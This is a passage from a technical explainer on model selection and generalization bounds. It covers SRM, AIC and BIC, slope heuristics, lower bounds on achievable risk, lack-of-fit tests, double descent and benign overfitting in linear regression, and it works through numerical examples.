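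To do well on the parity problem, a rule must choose a complex class with zero training error over every simpler class with a fairly high training error. The noise problem also has a complex class with zero training error, and its simplest classes have training errors at least as high as those in the parity problem. (The proof ensures this by adding an input on which all the parity functions agree, which scales their errors down.) A rule that chooses correctly for parity must therefore also reject the simplest classes in the noise problem, and so it fits the noise. Held-out data distinguishes the two problems, because the complex function predicts new labels perfectly in the parity problem and badly in the noise problem.

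Kearns and colleagues concede that the two problems have to be tuned to the sample size and that learning curves with such a sudden drop may be unusual in practice. A milder pair exists in regression, using the 100 fixed inputs and 100 orthonormal features of the running example. In one problem, the targets are pure noise with variance 1. In the other, there is no noise and each feature has a squared coefficient of 1/100. With m features, the expected training error is 1 − m/100 in both problems, but the expected excess risk is m/100 for the pure noise and 1 − m/100 for the pure signal. A rule that chooses m from these expected training errors has to choose the same m in both problems, and since the two excess risks add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

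AIC with the true noise variance would choose correctly in both cases, selecting no features for the noise problem and all 100 for the signal problem. The missing information is how much of the variation in the targets is noise, and held-out points would not always supply it. If the noise is Gaussian and the coefficients in the signal problem are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/100, the two problems generate data with exactly the same distribution. No method could then tell them apart without repeated measurements at the same inputs.

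### The dispute over SRM in regression

Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman disagreed with SRM's advocates about whether it works for regression in practice. In 2001 the three published *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a leading textbook, which compared SRM with AIC and BIC by simulation in two pages. It concluded that "SRM performs poorly overall", while AIC did well.

Vladimir Cherkassky had argued the opposite in *Model complexity control and statistical learning theory* (2002), which reported practical advantages for VC-based selection where the bounds "can be rigorously applied" and defended the theory as a framework even where they cannot. In 2003 Cherkassky and Ma responded to the textbook. They compared the rules on various data sets, including the textbook's own, using three kinds of estimator: linear models, linear models that use a selected subset of the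 inputs, and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the average target of the k closest examples. Models chosen by SRM predicted better than those chosen by AIC on all the data sets, and about as well as those chosen by BIC. Cherkassky and Ma attributed the textbook's contrary result to a loose interpretation and application of SRM.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2003) replied in *Note on "Comparison of Model Selection for Regression"* that they had made an honest attempt at the comparison but had apparently not applied SRM in the optimal way. They also admitted to careless errors in the original simulation. Cherkassky and Ma had found some of these in the source code, which Hastie and his colleagues had sent them. Later printings of the textbook corrected the errors and replaced "performs poorly overall" with "the performance of SRM is mixed".

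The corrected verdict is still much less favourable to SRM than Cherkassky and Ma's, and part of the reason may be that SRM leaves several decisions to the user, including the values of the constants and the estimate of the model's complexity. Cherkassky and Ma stress the second, and propose a new estimate for k-nearest neighbours, which has no coefficients to count. A common substitute for the number of parameters is n/k, which is 20 for 100 points and five neighbours. With d = 20, the practical formula multiplies the training error by 3.8. If the effective complexity were 8, it would multiply the error by 2.2, so two careful people can apply SRM to the same data and choose different models.

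Cherkassky and Ma's results fit reasonably well with the calculation on the running example, where the VC formula had the steepest penalty and AIC the mildest. A steeper penalty should make the VC formula fit noise less often on small, noisy samples. BIC, which also has a steep penalty but uses no VC theory, did about as well as SRM in their experiments. The evidence therefore supports a fairly severe penalty in the situations they tested, but it does not show that the penalty has to come from a PAC bound. It also applies only to the practical formula. The proven formula is infinite for five or more features at n = 100, so it could hardly have done as well.

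Mpoudeu and Clarke (2018), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, instead estimate the VC dimension from the data. They split samples in two and measure how far the average losses on the two halves can differ. This difference shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the dimension. They therefore repeat the measurement at several sample sizes, using resampled data, and find the dimension whose theoretical curve best fits the results. They then choose, from a list of nested models, the one whose dimension is closest to the estimate.

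Mpoudeu and Clarke compared this method with AIC, BIC, tenfold cross-validation and several others, and concluded that in realistic settings it is "fully competitive" and, unlike the others, rarely gives aberrant results. But the method does not minimize a bound on risk, so its success would not vindicate SRM. It is designed for cases where one of the listed models is true, and they prove that the probability of finding that model tends to 1. The estimate also depends on the sample sizes the user picks for the measurements. They call this choice "a nontrivial source of variability", although their extra round of resampling appears to reduce it.

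### Penalties fitted to the data

Another response to the conservatism of SRM is to keep the penalty but set its size from the data. *Model Selection and Error Estimation* shows that a penalty can be based on any approximate upper bound on the error, including one computed from the sample. The chosen function then does nearly as well as the best trade-off between approximation error and that penalty, so a tighter bound gives a better guarantee.

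One such penalty, the Rademacher penalty, measures how well a class can fit random signs. For yes/no functions, the user tosses a fair coin to assign each example +1 or −1, then looks for the function in the class whose errors best match the signs. A class that can match random signs on these inputs can also match noise in the labels, so it receives a large penalty. Lozano points out in *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization* that Vapnik's penalty is the same for every distribution, whereas the Rademacher penalty depends on the distribution of the data and can therefore be expected to do better.

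In the drug trial, for example, polynomials of degree 4 and degree 20 receive the same Rademacher penalty because they can produce the same patterns of yes and no at the five doses. But the penalty still accounts for functions that the learner would never choose, so the bound remains somewhat loose. Computing the penalty also requires searching the class for every set of signs, which can be as hard as minimizing the training error.

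Slope heuristics, which Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart proposed in the 2000s, use theory only for the shape of the penalty and set its size from the data. For least squares with m features, the penalty is κm/n, and the user has to find the constant κ.

Once the approximation error is negligible, each added feature lowers the expected training error by σ²/n, because each fits the same amount of noise. In the running example with noise variance 1, the error falls from 0.8 at 20 features to 0.4 at 60, or 0.01 per feature. The correct penalty per feature is 2σ²/n, which is twice this slope, or 0.02. The user can therefore plot training error against the number of features m, measure the slope where m is large, and double it to get the penalty. In the example this leads to the best choice of m at every noise level, since the slope changes with the noise.

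The user can also find κ without fitting a line, by increasing it until the chosen complexity drops sharply and then doubling the value at which the drop occurs. Just below that value, κ is too small to cancel the slope, so the rule chooses the most complex class. At noise variance 1, with the expected training errors, the rule chooses all 100 features for κ = 0.99 and seven for κ = 1.01. Doubling the critical value gives κ = 2, for which the rule chooses four features.

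Slope heuristics avoid the fault that Kearns and colleagues found when they halved the VC penalty, where one constant had to serve for all samples. The theorem about the noise and parity problems doesn't directly apply either, because slope heuristics use the whole curve of training errors rather than a fixed score for each class. But they still assume that the richest classes on the list have captured all the structure, so that any further drop in training error comes from fitting noise. In the example where the 100 features carry equal shares of a noiseless signal, the training error also falls by 0.01 per feature. The user would double this slope, conclude that the targets were pure noise, and choose no features.

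## Why the bounds do not diagnose underfitting or overfitting

Slope heuristics fail on the noiseless signal because a steady fall in training error can come from structure as well as from noise. The training error of a single fit is also ambiguous. A high error may come from a class that is too small or from noisy targets, and a low error may come from a good fit or from memorized noise. Vapnik's bound cannot distinguish these explanations because it depends only on the training error, the dimension, the sample size and the confidence level.

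### One training error, two remedies

Suppose the person with 100 points fits four features and gets a training error of about 0.96. In the running example, the expected training error is the approximation error plus σ²(1 − m/n), so many combinations of noise and misfit give this value. Here are two of them.

- **Noisy case:** the noise variance is 1, and the true function uses only the first feature, with a coefficient of 1.
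- **Missing-feature case:** the noise variance is 0.04, and the true function uses the first and fifth features, with coefficients of 1 and 0.96. Four features then have an approximation error of 0.96², or 0.9216, and noise adds 0.0384 to the training error.

| Features m | Training error, noisy case | Excess risk, noisy case | Training error, missing-feature case | Excess risk, missing-feature case |
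|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | **0.010** | 0.961 | 0.922 |
| 4 | 0.960 | 0.040 | 0.960 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.038 | **0.002** |

The modeler should drop three features in the noisy case and add one in the missing-feature case. Yet Vapnik's bound is the same for both four-feature fits, and the practical VC formula gives 1.71 for both, so she can't use either to decide which change to make. All values are expectations.

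Even the exact risk of the four-feature fit would not tell her whether she has the noisy case or the missing-feature case, because the risks are similar, at 1.04 and 0.963 respectively. She would also need to know the noise floor. Trying a fifth feature would distinguish the two cases, but only because the missing feature happens to be next on her list.

A low training error is just as ambiguous. With 80 features, a noise variance of 1 and no approximation error give an expected training error of 0.2 and a risk of 1.8. A noise variance of 0.04 and an approximation error of 0.192 give the same expected training error, but a risk of only 0.264.

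### What a large upper bound leaves open

An upper bound on risk can show that the risk is low, but not that it is high. A bound of 0.1 means the risk is at most 0.1 at the stated confidence level, however complex the class is. If the bound is 5, the risk could be 5 or 0.01. In the running example with noise variance 1, Vapnik's bound is vacuous for four features, even though four is the best choice.

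Similarly, a small bound on the gap between training error and risk can rule out serious overfitting, but a large one is not evidence of it, as Neal noted about bounds that rise with the VC dimension.

No bound on the gap between training error and risk can reveal approximation error, because approximation error raises both equally and leaves the gap unchanged. In the missing-feature case, the expected gap for four features is only 0.0032, although the excess risk is 0.923.

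A sharper proof would not always help. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, consider bounds for yes/no functions that depend only on the training set, the fitted function and the class. They prove that when the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples, no such bound is close to the risk for every learner and every distribution. In that case, any estimate of the risk from these three inputs is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49 percent of the combinations of learner and distribution that they consider.

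A simpler argument in the same paper shows how a function with zero risk can have a large bound. Suppose the targets exactly follow some function in the class, and a learner returns whichever perfect fit has the smallest bound. The true function is also a perfect fit, so the learner's bound is no larger than the true function's. If the true function had a small bound, the learner would have a small risk. But with so few examples, every learner has a high risk on many distributions, so the true function must often have a large bound on those distributions.

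This result does not cover the case of four features and 100 points, or held-out data, which Gastpar and colleagues treat as a measurement made after the fact. They also note that researchers disagree about which published bounds for neural networks it covers. A bound that takes the learning algorithm into account can fall outside the theorem, but they prove that if an algorithm learns certain rich families of functions well, no bound for that algorithm is tight on every distribution.

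### Lower bounds on the best risk in a class

To call a class too small, she needs to show that every function in it has a risk above some value. *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) examines when data can show this without assumptions about the distribution. It studies lower bounds on R(h\*), the lowest risk in the class, which includes the noise floor. A valid lower bound is a number computed from the sample that, for every distribution, exceeds R(h\*) with probability at most α.

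A modeler can easily get an upper bound on R(h\*) by fitting any function in the class and measuring its error on held-out data. A lower bound is harder because it has to hold for every function in the class, including those she has not tried. Always returning zero as the lower bound is valid but useless, and so is ignoring the data and returning infinity with probability α and zero otherwise. Whether she can do better depends mainly on how many points the class can fit exactly.

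**If the class cannot fit the n points exactly**, its smallest training error provides a lower bound. The fitted function f̂ minimizes the training error, so T(f̂) ≤ T(h\*). Since h\* does not depend on the sample, T(h\*) is an ordinary average with mean R(h\*). For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with 95 percent confidence at n = 100,

R(h\*) ≥ T(f̂) − 0.12

The margin of 0.12 does not depend on the dimension of the class, so it is the same for straight lines and polynomials of degree 20. If the loss has no upper limit, Markov's inequality still gives a lower bound. An average of nonnegative losses exceeds 20 times its mean with probability at most 5 percent, so T(f̂)/20 is a lower bound on the mean with probability at least 95 percent.

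Richer classes have weaker lower bounds because their training errors are smaller. For a linear function with d weights, the training error reaches zero when d equals n.

**If the class can fit far more than n² points exactly**, no valid lower bound is appreciably better than the useless ones. Müller and colleagues prove this by sampling twice:

1. Draw a long list of N examples from the true distribution, where N is much larger than n² but the class can still fit the whole list exactly.
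2. Draw n examples from the list at random, with replacement. These are an independent sample from a distribution that consists of the list alone. Some function in the class has zero risk under that distribution, so a valid lower bound must be zero with probability at least 1 − α.
3. If no example comes up twice, the n draws look exactly like n fresh examples from the true distribution. The chance of a repeat is at most n(n − 1)/(2N).

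On ordinary data, a valid lower bound is therefore positive with probability at most α + n(n − 1)/(2N). For n = 100, N = 1,000,000 and α = 0.05, this limit is 5.5 percent, while the method that ignores the data gives a positive bound 5 percent of the time. The limit holds even when the targets are pure noise and every function in the class predicts badly.

If the number of points the class can fit lies between n and n², the answer depends on the class. Müller and colleagues use piecewise constant functions and linear functions as examples. Functions on a line with at most 1,000 constant pieces can fit any sample of 100 points with distinct inputs exactly, so the training error is zero and of no use.

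But suppose one of these functions had zero risk. As in the birthday problem, at least two of the 100 inputs would share a piece with probability over 99 percent, and their targets would be identical. Because each piece is an interval, some pair of neighbouring inputs would also have identical targets. If she finds no such pair, she can reject the hypothesis that the class contains a perfect predictor. A similar argument gives a very small positive lower bound on R(h\*). With a million pieces, the inputs would rarely share a piece, so the method would fail.

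Linear functions are less favourable. With d weights, they can typically fit d points exactly. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Weihao Kong and Gregory Valiant, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the inputs, no method can reliably distinguish exactly linear targets from pure noise from n examples if n is less than some fixed fraction of d. The difficulty therefore begins when d is a constant multiple of n, well before d reaches n².

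The sampling argument also applies to the class of all functions, whose lowest risk is the noise floor. If inputs never repeat, this class fits any list of examples exactly, so the data cannot provide a useful lower bound on the noise floor. Without further assumptions, a modeler can never prove that her model's remaining error is noise.

She can sometimes prove that a class is too small by finding a better predictor outside it. In the missing-feature case, the training error of about 0.96 is evidence that no four-feature function has a much lower risk. A five-feature fit has a held-out error of about 0.042, so better prediction is clearly possible. Failing to find a better predictor would not prove that the class is large enough.

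### What assumptions about the inputs buy

Kong and Valiant show that, with some knowledge of the inputs, one can estimate how well the best linear function would predict, even with too few examples to find that function. In their basic result, the d inputs are uncorrelated, and each has mean zero and variance 1. The joint fourth moments of the inputs and the target must also be bounded, which excludes very heavy tails. The target can depend on the inputs in any way.

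Under these conditions, the best weight on each input is the expected value of the target times that input. The variance that the best linear function explains is the sum of the squared weights. For two independent examples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the product

y₁y₂(x₁·x₂)

has exactly this sum as its expected value. Kong and Valiant average the product over all pairs of examples and subtract the result from the average squared target. This gives an estimate of the risk of the best linear function.

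The method works because it estimates one number instead of d weights. An estimate of each weight would be very inaccurate, but many of the errors cancel in the sum. If the targets are pure noise with variance 1, the estimate of the explained variance has a standard deviation of about √(2d)/n. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, that is 0.14. Least squares would fit all 1,000 targets exactly, so its training error could not show that they are noise. With only 100 examples, the standard deviation is 1.4, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

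Any method needs at least on the order of √d examples. When n is of that order, d is of order n², which is again Müller and colleagues' limit. Kong and Valiant can reach this limit because of the assumptions about the inputs. Without those assumptions, linear functions become intractable once d is a multiple of n.

When the inputs are correlated in an unknown way, products over pairs give too much weight to directions in which the inputs vary a lot. Kong and Valiant correct for this by adding products over chains of three or more examples. Their theorem assumes that the inputs are a linear mixture of independent components, that the target is a linear function plus independent noise, and that the size of the weights and the variance of the inputs in any direction are limited. An error of order ε then requires on the order of d^(1 − √ε) examples, apart from factors that depend on ε. For ε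 = 0.01 this is d^0.9, so the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate still grows almost linearly with d. Without the limits on weights and variance, a strong signal could lie in a direction in which the inputs hardly vary, where a small sample would not show it.

Kong and Valiant tested the method by predicting the scores of 150,000 wines, between 80 and 100 points, from written tasting notes. They turned the notes into numerical features in two ways, and with the full data, linear functions of these features explained about 30 and 53 percent of the variance in the scores. The method gave promising estimates of the unexplained part from small samples. However, they had used the whole collection of notes, without the scores, to make the features less correlated, and had removed the 5 or 10 percent of directions with the least variance. A user with only a small sample would need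 another source of inputs to do this.

Later work, such as *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference for Multivariate High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2025), handles several targets at once and adds confidence intervals. But these estimates still combine noise with any nonlinear structure. If the best linear function leaves 47 percent of the variance unexplained, more data will not let a linear model reduce that share, but a nonlinear model might.

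Assumptions about the inputs have a similar effect for yes/no functions. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) studies how many examples it takes to tell whether noiseless labels follow some function in a class or differ from every function in it on at least a fraction ε of the inputs. For classifiers that split N-dimensional space with a flat boundary, this takes at least on the order of N/log N examples if the input distribution is unknown, nearly as many as learning the classifier takes. If the inputs are Gaussian, on the order of √N examples are enough.

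The VC dimension does not determine how many examples are needed to reject a class, so a class far too complex to learn can still be easy to reject. Blais and colleagues repeat an older example with N yes/no inputs, where the class contains every function that returns yes whenever the first input is yes. For N = 20, the VC dimension is 524,288. Yet if the labels differ from every function in the class on at least 5 percent of cases, 22 examples will reveal a violation with probability above two thirds.

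### Training error against held-out error

In practice, people use several simpler checks, each of which removes a different ambiguity. The most common is to compare the training error with the error on held-out data. *Validation curves*, a page in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, gives a rule for scores where higher is better. A model underfits if its training and validation scores are both low, and overfits if its training score is high but its validation score is low.

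Comparing the training error with the held-out error does show whether a low training error comes from memorizing noise. In the example with 80 features and a training error of 0.2, the held-out error would be about 1.8 if the fit had memorized noise and about 0.26 if it had not.

The rule does not distinguish a high error caused by noise from one caused by underfitting. Suppose the score is the share of the targets' variance that the fit explains. In the noisy case, the one-feature fit is the best available, and it scores about 0.5 on both sets of data. In the missing-feature case, the four-feature fit is badly wrong, and it also scores about 0.5 on both. If 0.5 counts as low, the rule classifies both fits as underfitting. The same scikit-learn page lists noise as a separate part of the error, but the rule leaves it out.

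The size of the gap is also a poor guide to which class is best. In the running example with noise variance 1, the expected gap is smaller for three features (0.06) than for four (0.08), but four features predict better. She should compare the classes' held-out errors instead.

### Learning curves

A learning curve can show whether more data would help. In the running example with a fixed number of features, the expected risk falls and the expected training error rises as n grows, and both approach the same limit. If they are still far apart, much of the error is estimation error, and more data should reduce it. If they have nearly met, more data will do little for this class. But the limit is the sum of the noise floor and the approximation error, and the curve does not separate them. With four features, the limit is 1 in the noisy case and 0.96 in the missing-feature case, so the two learning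 curves look much alike.

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, suggest drawing a learning curve from one data set by training on random subsets of different sizes, testing on the remaining examples and averaging over repetitions. Settings such as the degree of a polynomial should be chosen again at each size, because the best setting changes with n. Researchers often fit a power law with a nonzero limit to predict the error at larger sizes. Viering and Loog warn that the power law can itself overfit, and their review finds no single shape that suits all learners.

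In some learning curves, error rises with more data. By measuring at more sample sizes, *LCDB 1.1* (2025) finds more irregular curves than an earlier database of classification experiments, which had suggested that the large majority behave well. *LCDB 1.1* calls that conclusion premature.

The limit is hard to estimate because a slow decline resembles a curve that has levelled off. If the error is proportional to n^(−0.1), for example, ten times as much data reduces it by only 21 percent, yet it still approaches zero as n grows. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) proves that a finite stretch of an error curve cannot identify the limit. If we know only that the curve never rises, the limit could be anything from zero to the lowest observed error. In one of the paper's examples, the true limit is zero, but a fit to the curve gives an estimate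 equal to 96 percent of the lowest observed error.

### Residual checks

Residuals, the differences between the targets and the fitted values, often contain a pattern if the class is too small. In the missing-feature case, the average product of the residuals and the fifth feature is about 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the noisy case, it is about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This average clearly separates the two cases, although their training errors are the same.

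*How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, recommends plotting the residuals against every available variable, including those not in the model. One example is the calibration of a thermocouple, a temperature sensor. The residuals from a quadratic fit follow a strong cyclic pattern and have about fifty times the range of those from a more flexible fit, even though the quadratic looks reasonable on a plot of the data.

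A plot without a pattern is weaker evidence, because the missing structure may involve a variable that nobody plotted. If the variable wasn't recorded, its effect counts as noise for any model limited to the recorded inputs. Residual plots also cannot reveal overfitting. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with every fitted feature, so a fit with 80 features in the noisy case leaves small residuals with no visible relation to any feature.

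People can also see patterns that are due to chance. Formal tests react to trivial departures, and Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) found in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* that conventional tests reject adequate fits too often. They recommend a lineup, where viewers try to pick the real residual plot from among plots of data simulated as if the model were correct. Lineups need many human viewers, so *Automated Residual Plot Assessment With the R Package autovi* (2026) presents software that judges the plots with a computer vision model.

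### Repeated measurements

Repeated measurements at the same input, which give an estimate of the noise in the drug trial, are also the most direct way to address the ambiguity of a high training error. Müller and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply to them, because no function can fit two different targets at the same input.

NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified* describes the standard test for lack of fit. It splits the sum of squared residuals into two parts. Pure error is the variation of the targets around their mean at each input, and lack of fit is the variation of those means around the fitted curve. With n points, u distinct inputs and p coefficients, the test statistic is

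**(lack of fit / (u − p)) / (pure error / (n − u))**

If the model is correct and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, this ratio is usually near 1 and follows a known distribution. A much larger ratio shows that the class is too small.

Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* applies the test to a straight line that predicts the number of new bank accounts from the minimum deposit, using 11 points at six different deposits. Lack of fit accounts for 13,594 of the squared error and pure error for 1,148. Dividing each by its degrees of freedom gives a ratio of (13,594/4)/(1,148/5), or about 14.8, which is above the cut-off of about 5.2 at the usual 5 percent level. The line's large training error is therefore mostly misfit, which the total alone would not have shown.

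The test covers only the inputs that have been measured. In the drug trial with five doses, a polynomial of degree 4 passes through all five group means, so there is no lack of fit to test, but the curve may still be wrong between the doses. The repeats must also be independent. Lecture notes from Johns Hopkins warn against using several readings from the same subject, because these show only the variation within that subject. If the repeats in the trial were two measurements of each patient, they would leave out the differences between patients, so the noise estimate would be too low and an adequate model could appear to fit badly.

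If inputs never repeat exactly, similar inputs can sometimes be used instead. *Is the learner or the summary the limit?* (2026), a study of how well machine learning can estimate the energy of cosmic-ray air showers, uses the Gamma test. This method assumes that the true function is smooth, so examples with nearly the same inputs should have nearly the same targets apart from noise.

The study illustrates the idea with the targets x₁ + 0.3x₂² plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.30. With 64,000 training examples, the typical error is 0.307 for a flexible method based on decision trees and 0.523 for linear regression. Both learning curves have flattened, so neither curve alone shows whether a better model exists. Comparing the errors with the estimated noise level shows that only linear regression has much room for improvement. Because the estimate can be too high or too low, the study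 first checks the estimation method on artificial targets with known noise, where the estimate must be within 10 percent of the true level.

*SC3* (2026) studies models that predict how well chemicals dissolve in different solvents. It estimates the noise floor from repeated laboratory measurements, and fits learning curves to estimate the error each model would approach with unlimited data. For four models, that limit is 0.28 to 0.77 units above the noise floor on a logarithmic scale of solubility. *SC3* concludes that the models need a better representation of the molecules, not more data. The repeated measurements are good evidence that much of the remaining error is not noise. The claim that more data would not remove this error is less secure, because it depends on extrapolating the learning curves.

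## When the model has more parameters than data

With 100 features and 100 points, the fit in the running example reproduces every target and predicts badly. But neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, fit those examples perfectly and still predict well. Neal found that both the bias and the variance of neural networks fell as the networks got wider, contrary to a well-known claim from 1992 that lowering one raises the other. Linear regression can behave similarly, and we can calculate why it does.

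### The minimum-norm fit

When the number of features p exceeds the number of examples n, infinitely many weight vectors fit every target exactly. Minimum-norm least squares picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, also reaches this solution in linear regression if all weights start at zero.

In the simplest case, there is one training example, with input vector x and target y. The shortest weight vector that fits it is yx/|x|², with squared length y²/|x|². With p independent standard Gaussian features, |x|² is about p, so adding features shrinks the weights. If the target is pure noise with variance σ², the fit adds σ²/(p − 2) on average to the squared error of a new prediction.

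For n examples with inputs of the same kind, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact expected risk. The noise contributes

When minimum-norm least squares fits p parameters to n data points with independent standard Gaussian features, noise of variance σ² adds an expected σ² · p/(n − p − 1) to the squared prediction error on new data for p up to n − 2, and σ² · n/(p − n − 1) for p from n + 2 upwards.

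The expected risk is infinite when the number of features p is within one of the sample size n. At n = 100, noise contributes about 1.0, 10, 11 and 0.11 times its variance to the risk for 50, 90, 110 and 1,000 features respectively. Near p = n, there is little or no choice among exact fits, and some combination of the features hardly varies in the sample, so matching the noise along that combination takes very large weights. With many more features than data points, much smaller weights are enough.

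The fall beyond p = n has a price. The minimum-norm weights always lie in the n-dimensional space that the input vectors span, so the fit can recover only the part of the true weight vector that lies in that space. On average this part has a share n/p of the squared length. If S is the sum of the squared true weights, the bias term is therefore

**S · (1 − n/p)**

At p = 1,000 the fit loses 90 percent of the signal, even if the targets contain no noise.

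The table applies these formulas to the running example's coefficients, with noise variance 1, n = 100, and independent Gaussian features instead of the fixed ones. When p < n, the third column gives the approximation error.

| Features p | Noise term | Bias or approximation error | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | **0.05** |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
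| 110 | 11.11 | 0.12 | 11.23 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.32 | 1.33 |

The risk falls, rises to a peak at p = n and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. In this example, the second descent ends barely below the excess risk of always predicting 0, which is 4/3. The best fit with more than 100 features uses about 750 and has an excess risk of 1.31, about 27 times that of the fit with four features. The class with 1,000 features has almost no approximation error, so nearly all of its excess risk is estimation error, although only 0.11 of it comes from noise.

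### When the second descent goes lower

The running example orders its features from most to least useful. Belkin and colleagues compare this with picking features at random. Their example has 100 features, 40 examples, squared weights that add up to 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. By their formula, the risk is 1.04 with no features. It rises to 1.72 with 20 random features, because the features left out act as extra noise, and falls to 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model is the best.

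If the squared weights fall as 1/j² and the user adds features in that order, the risk is lowest with about 14 features, at 0.12, and is still 0.67 with all 100. A few features are therefore the better choice for a person who knows which ones matter, but someone who doesn't know may do better with all of them. Belkin and colleagues associate the first case with scientific work, where people design their features, and the second with much of machine learning. They proved their second result, which concerns Fourier features, for noiseless data. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) extends it to noisy data.

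*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) studies the same fit when n and p are both large. In one of its models, every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, like readings from many sensors in one room. Each added feature gives more information about those variables, so the risk can keep falling as p grows.

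Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights and no longer fits the data exactly. When the features are independent and have equal variance, ridge regression with the best penalty has lower risk than the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of p to n and every noise level. In the running example, it would reduce the excess risk from 11.2 to about 0.8 at 110 features, and from 1.31 to about 1.26 at 1,000. The peak at p = n is therefore caused by fitting without a penalty. When the features are many noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, though, the best penalty can shrink to zero, which leaves the minimum-norm fit.

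*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading double descent as a rule that larger models always generalize better. Double descent also doesn't contradict the trade-off between bias and variance, since the error in each row of the table above is still the sum of a bias term and a variance term.

### Benign overfitting

Fitting all the noise does little harm in some regression problems. This is called benign overfitting, and whether it happens depends largely on the scale of the features.

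If we use 10,000 features in the running example and multiply all but the first four by 0.01, the class still contains exactly the same functions, because larger weights can undo the scaling. But a scaled feature now needs a weight 100 times as large to make the same contribution, so the minimum-norm fit uses the four unscaled features for most of the signal and the scaled ones to fit what remains.

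To see how this works, fix the weights on the strong features and let z be the vector of the n remaining residuals. If there are N weak features with variance s², the shortest weights on them that reproduce z have a squared length of about |z|²/(Ns²). The total squared length to minimize is therefore about

|strong weights|² + |z|²/(Ns²)

This is ridge regression on the strong features with penalty Ns², which is about 1 here. The penalty is small compared with n = 100, so the fit shrinks the strong weights by only about 1 percent. The weights on the weak features add about |z|²/N, or roughly σ²n/N = 0.01, to the squared error of a new prediction.

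The expected excess risk is about 0.06 with the rescaling, compared with 1.33 without it and 0.05 for the four features alone. The rescaling doesn't change the number of parameters, the pseudo-dimension or the training error, so no measure based only on these could explain the drop from 1.33 to about 0.06.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found the general condition. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the input covariance, which are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. After removing the k largest, two effective ranks describe the rest:

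rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)²/(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining N eigenvalues are equal, both ranks are N. If one dominates, both are near 1. Let k\* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. Then, up to constants, the noise contributes

**σ² · (k\*/n + n/R)**, with R taken at k\*.

In the rescaled example, k\* is 4 and R is 9,996, so this gives 4/100 + 100/9,996, or about 0.05. The ratio of the inputs' total variance to the largest eigenvalue must also be small compared with n, or the fit loses the signal. This ratio is 5 in the rescaled example but 10,000 in the original.

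Overfitting is thus benign when the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. For a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions, this depends delicately on how fast the eigenvalues decay. Eigenvalues that fall like 1/k² decay too fast, and those that fall like 1/k have an infinite sum. Among sequences of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), only those with α = 1 and β above 1 work. Many more sequences work if the dimension is finite but grows faster than the sample size, and the variance in every direction includes the same small amount.

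*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the same facts in terms of information. The fit stores the same amount of label noise at every p above n, but its predictions express less of it as p grows.

The result also depends on which norm the fit minimizes. In some settings, the popular training method Adam leads to the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives conditions under which overfitting is benign for this norm and many others, without assuming Gaussian inputs. For the ordinary norm, the condition is that Ns² is much smaller than n, and n is much smaller than N. For the largest-weight norm, N²s² has to be much smaller than n.

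The rescaled example fails the second test, since N²s² is about 10,000. A calculation like the one above would put every weight in the solution below about 0.2, although the first true coefficient is 1. For solutions that minimize the sum of absolute weights, Barzilai and Shamir prove that benign overfitting can fail completely. When inputs are randomly plus or minus a constant, the excess risk can grow like σ² ln n. Earlier work had found benign overfitting for this norm with Gaussian inputs.

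A person with 100 data points can't easily use these conditions to choose a model. The constants are unspecified, and the conditions depend on the covariance of the inputs. When overfitting is benign, the sample covariance estimates the small eigenvalues very poorly. A large collection of inputs without targets would help, and so would knowing how the features were constructed.

### Bounds for models that fit perfectly

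Vapnik's formula does not apply when the dimension exceeds the sample size. Any bound that rises with the number of parameters favors a model with 110 features over one with 1,000. Both models have zero training error, but the expected risk is 12.2 for the smaller model and 2.3 for the larger one. A bound based on the size of the weights looks more promising, because the weights shrink as p grows.

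Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, study bounds on excess risk that depend only on the fitted function, the sample size and the confidence level. They require a bound to hold for a broad set of distributions and not to get much worse when the sample grows by up to a factor of two. They show that for every such bound there are well-behaved distributions, with Gaussian inputs, on which the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit shrinks to zero while the bound stays above a constant at most sample sizes.

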